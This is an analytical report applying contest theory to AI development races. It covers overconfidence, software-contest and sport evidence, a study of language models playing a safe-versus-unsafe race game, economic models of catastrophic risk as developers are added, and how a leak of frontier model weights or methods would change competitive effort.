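Whether overconfidence raises spending depends on how many people compete. In *Overconfidence in Tullock contests*, contestants overestimate the effect of their own effort by a factor of λ. Greater overconfidence raises effort if λ is below n − 1 and lowers it if λ is above n − 1. In a raffle, the model gives

each contestant's outlay = λ · (n − 1) · V / (λ + n − 1)²

Suppose everyone believes that each of their tickets counts double, so λ = 2.

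| Contestants | Dissipation with accurate beliefs | Dissipation with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 111% |
| 10 | 90% | 149% |

With one rival, an overconfident contestant thinks they are already well ahead and relaxes. With many rivals, they think their chance of winning is small but overestimate how much extra effort will improve it. Overconfidence therefore increases how much an additional contestant adds to total effort. In the table, the third contestant adds 31 percentage points instead of 17.

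This kind of overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation for overspending in the laboratory. In a raffle, the best outlay for a risk-neutral contestant who cares only about money is never more than a quarter of the prize, whatever they expect their rivals to spend. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* shows that such overconfidence does not change that maximum. Yet participants spent an average of between 30% and 33% of the prize in groups of two, four and nine, and more than 31% in both kinds of three-person group with a 180-token budget. Some participants must have been making other mistakes or competing for something besides money.

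Overconfidence should also attract too many entrants, but Anderson and Stafford found too few. Overconfidence may still matter more outside the laboratory, because an AI developer has to guess how much progress another billion dollars will buy, while a participant in a laboratory raffle knows that one token buys one ticket.

Risk aversion and biased judgements of probability are weaker explanations for overspending. Risk aversion usually lowers spending, and Sheremeta cites several experiments in which risk-averse participants spent less than others. People may also exaggerate small chances and underrate larger ones. With a standard estimate of this bias, 15 contestants would spend slightly more than predicted, but two contestants would each spend only 13% of the prize instead of 25%. In practice, each spends more than 25%, so this bias cannot explain their behaviour on its own.

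### Software contests and sport

Field studies involve experienced contestants and more realistic tasks. In *Incentives and problem uncertainty in innovation contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) found that having more entrants in software contests lowered average performance but could improve the best result. Each contestant has a weaker incentive when there are more rivals, but the organiser has more attempts to choose from.

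Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016), in *Performance responses to competition across skill-levels in rank order tournaments*, found that most software contestants performed worse when they had more rivals, while the most skilled performed better. This resembles the raffle result in which a favourite spends more and the others spend less when a weak contestant joins.

These studies fit the theory better than the laboratory results on group size, perhaps because the contestants were experienced and were spending their own time. But scores do not measure hours worked, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of the prize the contestants used up. Software contestants also enter one contest after another for modest prizes, while AI developers make large commitments that they cannot easily reverse.

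Drugov and Ryvkin list five studies that use sport to test the superstar effect, which is how people respond to a dominant rival. Brown (2011) found that a superstar's presence worsened other players' performance in golf, and Bilen and Matros (2020) found the same in chess. Studies of sprinting, track and field, and swimming found that other athletes did better when a superstar competed.

The results from golf and chess match the theoretical example in which two equal incumbents cut their outlays after a much stronger contestant joins. The other three results do not, but they don't test the example in isolation. A swimmer may go faster beside a strong rival because the rival sets the pace, even if the chance of winning has fallen. Many competitions also reward second or third place, so weaker athletes still have a reason to compete. An AI developer's reaction to a dominant rival would probably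 depend on whether coming second was worth anything.

### Language models in an AI development race

The experiment closest in subject to the AI race used language models as players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models run companies in a simplified development race and compared the models with people who had played the two-company version in an earlier study. The experiment can show how players respond to their rivals, but it cannot measure dissipation because players choose how fast to develop, not how much to spend.

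In each round, each company chooses Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns the company slightly more in that round, whatever its rival does. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. When it ends, the company that is ahead wins 100 points, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. The loser gets no prize and faces no risk of a setback.

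Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but people's behavior varied more. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the people, but every race Claude Opus 5 played fell into two of them. A simulated race between copies of one model could therefore miss much of the variety in how real decision-makers behave.

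People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so or if they had fallen behind. GPT-5-nano's choices were best predicted by its position in the race, and Claude Sonnet 5's by the rival's last move, as people's were.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model's rate rose steadily with more companies. But the payments in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, and there was no matching two-company race, so the results do not isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

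It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. For the models that played the races, changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the people, risk preference measured before the game had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe.

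## Converting total effort into social harm

Dissipation is a poor measure of harm in a dangerous race because it includes only what the contestants spend, whereas a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the contest. An extra contestant can also raise total effort while making a catastrophe less likely, depending on the source of the danger.

### Waste, useful effort and catastrophe

If contestants pay for their own losses, their total spending cannot exceed the prize on average, but the harm from a catastrophe is not limited by the size of the prize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the cost of developing a product differs from its cost to society, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

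A rough measure that includes both kinds of loss is

expected net harm = (1 − b) · total outlay + q · L

where b is the value to other people of each dollar of effort, q is the probability of a catastrophe, and L is what it would cost everyone, including outsiders.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion. In a raffle, a third equal contestant raises total outlay from $50 billion to about $67 billion, so waste rises by $17 billion if the effort is useless to others. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a rise of 0.17 percentage points in its probability would do as much expected harm, and an equal fall would cancel the extra waste. Whether a third AI developer is harmful could therefore depend mainly on a small change in the probability of catastrophe, q, which dissipation does not measure.

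Dissipation can also overstate waste, because some effort is useful to others, such as the better service that regulated airlines offered in Posner's example. If each dollar of effort is worth 60 cents to other people, only about $27 billion of the $67 billion is wasted. If each dollar is worth more than a dollar to them, extra effort is a net benefit before counting the danger. This value per dollar, b, probably falls as contestants join, because society gains no more when three laboratories pay for the same discovery than when one does.

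Risk can change while dissipation stays the same. In an earlier example, a newcomer 2.5 times as productive as each of the two incumbents left total outlay at $50 but raised effective effort by two thirds, from 50 to 83.3 units. If risk depends on how much development gets done, the newcomer increased risk without increasing dissipation.

### Total effort and the largest project

Going from two to three equal contestants in a raffle raises total effort by a third and lowers each contestant's effort by 11%. If each contestant's project could cause a catastrophe on its own, with a small probability proportional to its effort, the risk of catastrophe rises by about a third. If the risk is instead proportional to the effort of the largest project alone, it falls by 11%.

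In intermediate cases, every project adds some risk, but large projects are disproportionately dangerous. The table shows how the total danger changes if the risks are small enough to be summed.

| Effect of doubling a project's effort on its danger | Change when a third contestant joins | Change when a fourth joins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +33% | +13% |
| 4 times | +19% | −5% |
| 8 times | +5% | −20% |
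| 16 times | −6% | −32% |

Adding a third contestant lowers the danger only if doubling a project's effort makes it at least 11 times as dangerous. For a fourth contestant, the required increase in danger is much smaller, because the fourth adds less to total effort and reduces the others' efforts by more.

These figures apply to equal contestants. When contestants are unequal, entry can make the largest project larger. In an earlier example with a leader and one weak follower, the leader's effort rose from 22.2 to 24 units when a second weak follower entered. A newcomer much stronger than the incumbents may have the largest project.

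Effort is also an imperfect measure of recklessness, because a laboratory can spend heavily and still be careful. Economists have therefore built models in which contestants choose how much safety to give up.

### When the most reckless project sets the risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a Tullock contest in which players choose how loosely to restrict a technology instead of how much to spend. One example is the wartime fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that were possible, the danger would depend only on the most powerful bomb.

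Each of N players chooses a level of looseness, x. A catastrophe occurs if the loosest choice exceeds a critical level that nobody knows in advance. Let F(x) be the probability that a looseness of x is enough to cause one. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete under Tullock's rule with x in place of effort, because a less restricted technology is more powerful. Losing the contest is worth zero, a catastrophe costs every player 1, and winning is worth v:

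payoffᵢ = (1 − F(x_max)) · pᵢ · v − F(x_max)

where x_max is the loosest choice. Looseness has no direct cost.

A player who is stricter than the loosest rival can relax to that rival's level without adding risk. In any equilibrium with fixed choices, all players are therefore equally loose, even if some have more to gain from winning. The player with the most to gain (the highest v) determines which levels can be equilibria, because that player has the most reason to loosen further.

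Loosening by 1% beyond the common level raises a player's chance of winning by

r · (N − 1) / N² percentage points

This term also appears in the formula for each contestant's outlay in a symmetric contest. With r = 1, it is 0.25 points with two players, 0.22 with three and 0.19 with four, so each player gains less from recklessness as the number of players grows.

A player who causes a catastrophe loses 1 plus the expected prize, v/N. The expected prize also shrinks as players join, which makes a catastrophe slightly less costly to each of them. The main loss does not shrink, since, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". Dividing the gain by the loss gives the incentive to take risks:

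r · v · (N − 1) / (N · (N + v))

In the safest equilibrium, this normally equals the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when looseness rises by 1%. If v is at most 1, the expression never rises as more players join, so recklessness is worst with two players. A player with v = 1 would be indifferent between losing the contest safely and taking a 50-50 gamble between victory and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that gamble, which would put v below 1.

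In this model, a lone developer would take no risk because it wins whatever it does. Adding a second developer creates the danger, and adding more after that reduces it.

Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, even when a safer one exists, because if everyone else has abandoned all restraint, a player who holds back only reduces its own chance of winning. When the contest is decisive enough, it is the only equilibrium in which players don't randomize. If recklessness also costs money, as a larger investment would, a decisive contest doesn't have to end in complete recklessness.

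The benefit of extra players is smaller in decisive contests than Polborn's numerical example suggests. With v = 0.1, r = 30 and a risk that rises in proportion to looseness, the formula gives a 42% probability of catastrophe with two players, 39% with three and 21% with ten. But the formula only rules out gains from small changes in looseness, and with three or more players a larger change can be profitable. Ruling out profitable larger changes as well raises the probability to about 40% with three players and 34% with ten, still below the 42% with two.

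### One hidden threshold or several

Polborn's players all face the same unknown threshold. If each project instead has its own independent threshold, one project can cause a catastrophe even if the others are safe. With independent thresholds and r = 1, the equilibrium choices are the same as in Polborn's safest equilibrium, but the overall risk is very different. The table uses v = 0.1 and a risk that rises in proportion to looseness.

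| Players | Probability of catastrophe, one shared threshold | Probability of catastrophe, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8.5% |

Each player becomes more careful as others join, but with separate thresholds there are more chances for something to go wrong.

AI development probably involves both kinds of risk. If leading developers train similar systems in similar ways, a flaw in the method could affect all of them, which would resemble a shared threshold. A security failure or a badly supervised deployment is more likely to be confined to one developer. A newcomer therefore adds more danger if its methods or management differ from the incumbents'.

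### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Polborn later found, with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, that more firms do increase the danger. Their paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival.

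If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry shifts towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms expect to lose from the arrival of AGI but race anyway. With fewer firms, each expects to gain. Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago's public policy school, explained to the school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it competed, so the firm may as well try to win.

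As a simplified example, suppose winning is worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs each firm $50 billion, and AGI has a 25% chance of being catastrophic however many firms compete. With five equal firms, each expects to gain $15 billion from the prize and lose $12.5 billion from the danger. With six, the expected gain and loss are equal. With ten, the expected gain is only $7.5 billion, so each firm expects to be $5 billion worse off than if nobody built AGI. Each firm keeps racing anyway, because dropping out would give up its chance at the prize and still leave it facing the $12.5 billion expected loss. In the full model, the risk also changes with the number of firms.

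Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources may make development safer, because the firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. Restricting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms.

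These results on fragmentation hold the industry's total resources fixed. They do not directly show the effect of a newcomer entering with its own chips and money, because that would add to the total.

### Adding laboratories with their own computing power

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines laboratories racing through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. It devotes a fixed 5% to safety and uses the rest to serve customers.

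Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, V. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by 2.5. Each laboratory also has a business worth B that it keeps even if it loses. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the prize and every laboratory's business.

In Gan's baseline, slowing down reduces the danger because safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the takeoff period. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For N equal laboratories it is

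hurdle = N · d + κ · (N − 1) · V / (V + N · B)

where d is the monthly discount rate and κ measures how much a head start matters. In the baseline, d is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% per month and the prize is worth three times B.

The hurdle rises with N for two reasons. First, Gan scales the hazard so that each laboratory contributes 1/N of the industry's total at a given research share. Adding a laboratory therefore makes each one responsible for less of the danger. Second, it adds a rival from which a laboratory with a head start can take the prize.

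| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory to maximise their combined profits. Its hurdle is only 0.25% because a head start has no value when all laboratories move together and because the industry takes into account all the danger it creates.

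These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would put half their computing power into research, so the row for three laboratories is an assumption. The row for four shows the maximum research share, since 5% has to go to safety. If the assumed risk for three racing laboratories is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium.

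Both the contest and the shared danger contribute to the result. If being early did not help win the prize, three laboratories would use 0.33% of their computing power for research, and the probability of a catastrophe would be 12%. If they still competed but each took full account of the danger it added, they would use 3.1% and the probability would be 33%.

Devoting more computing power to safety only partly offsets these pressures. If every laboratory had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, research would rise from 50% to 75% of computing power, leaving less for customers. The probability of a catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited research.

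### Fixing the hazard of each laboratory

In the baseline, a newcomer adds danger only by speeding up research, because the hazard from every other laboratory falls to offset the newcomer's own. Gan also considers the more natural case in which each laboratory's hazard at a given research share stays the same when others join. With V = 3B, the hurdle is then 7.5% per month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five.

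Each laboratory added after the third makes the others slow down. Each laboratory faces the same hurdle whether there are two or five, so it chooses the same research share, but five laboratories produce 2.5 times as much cumulative hazard as two. Gan finds that total risk rises with every added laboratory from one to five in the calibrated cases, though other assumptions could reverse this result.

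The contest term in this version of Gan's model depends on the number of contestants in exactly the same way as Polborn's incentive to take risks. Both are proportional to

v · (N − 1) / (N · (N + v))

if v is what a contestant gains by winning, divided by what a losing contestant would lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, v is V/B, or 3. The incentive is strongest when N is close to 1 + √(1 + v), which is about two contestants if v = 0.1, three if v = 3 and five if v = 15.

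The relevant value of v depends on whose losses the decision-makers count. Polborn's players may fear for their own lives, so a catastrophe is much worse for them than losing the contest. Gan's laboratories count only their commercial stakes. An executive who cares mainly about surviving would become more careful when a third developer joined. A company with a small existing business and a very large prize to win might become more reckless if it treated a catastrophe as an ordinary bankruptcy.

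The models also differ in what a newcomer brings and how the dangers combine.

| Model | What changes when a contestant joins | Source of the risk | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polborn | One more player can cross the shared threshold | Loosest project only | Falls from two players upwards if v is at most 1 |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms share the same resources | Too little safety for the speed | Rises |
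| Gan, baseline | More computing power, but less hazard from each laboratory | All projects | Rises |
| Gan, fixed hazard per laboratory | More computing power and more sources of hazard | All projects | Rises in the calibrated cases, even when each laboratory slows down |

The last case seems closest to that of an AI developer that enters with its own staff and computing power, unless the main danger is a flaw common to every developer's methods. None of the models measures the whole effect on society. Gan leaves out what customers gain from AI and what people outside the laboratories would lose in a catastrophe, so a higher probability of catastrophe does not by itself measure net harm.

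### When a shared loss does not deter

One might expect a large enough catastrophe to frighten everyone out of the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows that it may have no effect at all on the decision to deploy first. Two players compete to deploy AGI, which has a value of A and is safe with probability s. Deployment costs the leader I, and a catastrophe costs each player D. If the winner takes everything,

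leader's payoff = s · A − (1 − s) · D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − s) · D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever A is above I/s, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and AGI is safe with probability 80%. Each player deploys if AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each of them $100 billion, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when AGI is worth more than $37.5 billion. Between these two values, the players race even though the leader expects to lose money. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion, the region extends up to $262.5 billion.

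A player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's may race harder when the stakes are larger. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, going first reduces its expected loss from a $100 billion catastrophe by $10 billion. That covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value.

Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to go first. In the example with equal safety and a $100 billion catastrophe, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives 40% of AGI's value. Tan also finds that the region disappears if the leader is privately liable for enough of the damage.

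The cancellation assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately with the same chance of a catastrophe. If the other player would wait too, delay would leave more time for safety research, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable when the expected loss exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the players in that model choose before the race begins. In Polborn's model, the cancellation applies only to players who are stricter than the loosest one, because anyone who becomes looser than that adds to the risk.

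Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can delay deployment because firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves. Firms are more likely to deploy prematurely when their technologies are more closely correlated, because first-mover advantages then more often outweigh the benefit of waiting.

### Watching rivals and stopping

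Contestants in a static contest cannot adjust their effort during the contest in response to each other's restraint. Gan's laboratories each choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so none can promise to stay slow only while the others do. If one of three laboratories cuts its share to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

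In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms observe each other. Both advance their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. Only the more advanced firm's progress creates a danger, and a disaster wipes out both firms' profits. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from what it has already built, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

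At some point, the risk of continuing becomes large enough that a firm would stop if its rival had already stopped. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, because each can count on the remaining firms to stop in turn.

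In one example, firms compete for shares of a market. Each unit of development raises the value of the market to a firm by about 35% and multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.7. The rate of disaster starts at 0.2 and grows by about 49% with each unit. Two firms stop after at most 3.5 units. If their market shares did not depend on technology, the limit would be 1.0 unit.

A third equal firm would raise the limit from 3.5 to 3.9 units, although only the most advanced firm creates any danger. In this model, a firm loses only its own profits in a disaster, so a firm with a third of the market has less to lose than a firm with half. Polborn's model gives the opposite result when v is small.

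The limit can disappear if firms learn of each other's decisions late. A firm that stops falls behind while its rival, unaware that it has stopped, keeps adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Firms may also suspect that their rival would never stop, whatever they did. With too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, firms may either stop at once or race to disaster, and faster detection does not always help. It can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.

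*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, allows firms to pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. If it is moderate, both are equilibria, and if it is high, only pacing is. Greater danger can therefore restrain the firms, unlike in Tan's model, because a leader that pauses reduces the risk of losing its own future profits.

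Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, but it does not always rule out racing. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

These models have only two firms, apart from the extension to more firms under immediate observation. Mutual restraint may break down more easily with three firms, as the experiment by Baik and colleagues suggested. If so, a third developer could increase the danger even if a static contest model predicts that each developer will become more careful.

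## Estimating the effect of a leak of frontier AI technology

A leak of AI technology raises total effective effort if the recipient has the computing power to use it and the leak makes a new rival viable or strengthens an existing one. In the example here, the increase is about 4%. A similar fall in the value of winning would cancel it, so an estimate has to include the leak's effect on that value as well as on the recipient.

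### The steps

1. Say what leaked and who received it.
2. Decide whether the leak lowers the recipient's unit cost, its entry cost or neither.
3. Test whether the recipient is viable. Its unit cost must be below the participation threshold, and its expected profit must cover any entry cost it still has to pay.
4. Calculate everyone's effort with the recipient included.
5. If the recipient lacks the computing power to spend that much, cap its outlay and calculate again.
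6. Choose a measure of harm that fits the danger.

The second step takes the most judgement, because different kinds of leak help in different ways.

| What leaks | Likely effect on the recipient |
|---|---|
| The weights (learned parameters) of a finished model | Lower entry cost, since the recipient can skip training a comparable model |
| Training methods, code or know-how | Lower unit cost while the methods stay current |
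| A model's outputs, used to train another model | Lower cost of catching up, but little help in getting ahead |
| Plans or spending figures | No change in costs, though rivals may choose different outlays |
| Anything the recipient could already download | None |

Stolen weights can also lower unit cost if the model is good enough to help with research.

### A worked example

Suppose r = 1, three incumbents have unit costs of 1, 1 and 1.2, and a potential rival has a unit cost of 2. The participation threshold is half the sum of the incumbents' costs, or 1.6, so the rival spends nothing. Total effective effort is 2V/3.2, or 0.625V, and the incumbents spend 65.6% of the prize.

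A leak then cuts the rival's cost to 1.4. The rival now competes, and total effective effort rises to 3V/4.6, or 0.652V. The table compares this with other possible leaks.

| Rival's situation | Rival's chance | Each leader's effort | Total effective effort | Dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1.6 or more | 0% | 0.234V | 0.625V | 65.6% |
| Cost of 1.4, can spend only 0.02V | 2.3% | 0.233V | 0.632V | 66.8% |
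| Cost of 1.4, no limit | 8.7% | 0.227V | 0.652V | 70.3% |
| Cost of 1, no limit | 28.6% | 0.204V | 0.714V | 73.5% |

A leak that cut the rival's cost from 2 to 1.7 would not change effort, although it might look serious to the company whose technology leaked.

Entry costs can keep the rival out even at a unit cost of 1.4. Its expected profit before entry costs is only 0.76% of the prize, or about $760 million if the prize is worth $100 billion. It would stay out if it first had to spend $1 billion on facilities and staff that did not themselves improve its chance of winning. Conversely, if only entry costs were keeping out a rival with a unit cost of 1.4, stolen weights could bring it in by lowering its entry costs, even if its unit cost stayed the same.

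The recipient may also be an incumbent, in which case counting new entrants would miss the leak's effect. If the leak cuts the third incumbent's cost from 1.2 to 1, total effective effort rises to 0.667V, which is more than when a new rival enters at 1.4. Dissipation rises only to 66.7%, and the participation threshold falls to 1.5, so outsiders find it harder to compete.

If someone posts the technology online, many rivals might reach a cost of 1.4. As their number grows, total effective effort approaches 0.714V, the same as when a single rival matches the leaders. Dissipation approaches 81.6%, compared with 73.5% in the single-rival case, because the many weaker rivals pay more for each unit of effort.

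### Three measures of harm for the same leak

In the main case, where one rival's cost falls to 1.4, total outlay rises by 7%, total effective effort rises by 4% and each leader's effort falls by 3%. An analyst worried about waste would use total outlay. The right measure of danger is total effective effort if every project adds danger in proportion to its effort, or the leader's effort if only the largest project is dangerous.

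When every project adds some danger but large ones are disproportionately dangerous, the leak reduces total danger if doubling a project's effort makes it more than about 2.5 times as dangerous. This threshold is much lower than the 11 times required when a third equal contestant joins two others, because the leak adds a small rival.

That calculation assumes that the recipient is as careful as the incumbents. It may be less careful, because it gets the model without the people who understand its failures. If doubling effort makes a project four times as dangerous, the leak lowers the total danger by 6% when everyone is equally careful. This benefit disappears if the recipient's project is at least 3.5 times as dangerous as an incumbent's project of the same size.

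Some harm also falls outside the contest. A recipient with no hope of winning the race could still misuse a stolen model, for example in cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once a model's weights are public, people can remove its safeguards and its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it. The same is true of a stolen copy.

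### What the recipient could already download

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the baseline for estimating the effect of a leak, because a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best of them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this difference by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, stealing the best public model would have put the thief about three months ahead of someone who downloaded Kimi. Stealing an unreleased model could put the thief further ahead because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

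Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
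| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can handle. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for cyber skills. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks. Open models look much closer to the frontier on tests whose questions are public, possibly because developers can train for them. The private tests are probably a better guide to what a thief would gain.

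It is also hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the cyber lag, which was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. But Epoch AI's estimate for general capability is longer than its earlier average of three months. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind, which is further back than Llama 3.1 had been the year before. *How far behind are open models?*, however, found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1's release.

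None of these lags translates directly into a unit cost. A developer that is three months behind may have a high unit cost, meaning that it pays more for each unit of progress, or it may be spending less or waiting for others to show what works.

### A stolen model ages

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4, and 93 days behind 29 days later. By Raschka's measure, any model that stays the same falls one day further behind each day. A stolen frontier model would start level with the frontier and then fall behind at the same rate, unless the thief could improve it.

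Leaked methods also lose value as the incumbents improve. In the worked example, the rival has a cost of 1.4 relative to the incumbents. If they become 14% more productive and the rival does not, its relative cost returns to 1.6 and it drops out. This would take about ten weeks if the incumbents' productivity doubled every year. A single theft may therefore make a rival viable only briefly, while a continuing leak, such as a steady movement of staff, could keep it in the contest.

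A recipient's existing computing power also becomes a smaller share of the world's total over time. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a company that adds no chips would lose half its share every seven months.

### How much the recipient can spend

In the worked example, a limit of 0.02V, about a twelfth of what each leader spends, removes about three quarters of the leak's effect on effective effort. Even if the leak gave this rival the leaders' unit cost, the limit would keep total effective effort to 0.635V instead of 0.714V.

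Some real gaps are about that large. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI between 5% and 10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. The leaders' spending is also growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

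The national totals are similarly unequal. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power from 2022 onwards and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 10%, despite having 18% of the chips, because it relied more on less powerful ones. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 largest AI data centres are in China.

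RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that the United States' more important advantage was its larger and better stock of chips. Chinese models had not quite caught up by the end of 2026, but the argument about chips looks sound. A leak might therefore change the ranking of models more than the amount of effort, because copying can bring a model close to the frontier but does not provide the chips to train the next one.

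Kyle Chan told Congress that export controls and a shortage of capital both constrain Chinese laboratories, especially startups. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

A state might remove the limit by pooling its companies' chips. The AI Futures Project notes that the relevant quantity is the computing power in a single project, and that China could catch up or lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States did. On these rough figures, all of China's computing power together would be about two thirds of Google's. The rival in the example wants to spend only a third as much as each leader, so a limit that high would not affect it. The limit therefore depends on whether a startup or a government receives the technology.

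Export controls also affect unit cost. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. Suppose a rival pays 60% more than the leaders for computing power and needs 25% more of it to make the same progress. If computing power is its only cost, its unit cost is 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, as in the example. A leak of all the leaders' methods would eliminate the need for 25% more computing power but not the 60% higher price. The rival's unit cost would fall to 1.6, which is exactly the participation threshold, so it would still stay out.

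This result is sensitive to the rival's other costs. If computing power is only half of the leaders' costs and the rival pays the same prices as they do for everything else, its price disadvantage is 30% instead of 60%. Matching the leaders' methods would then lower its unit cost to 1.3, and it would compete.

### Copying and theft

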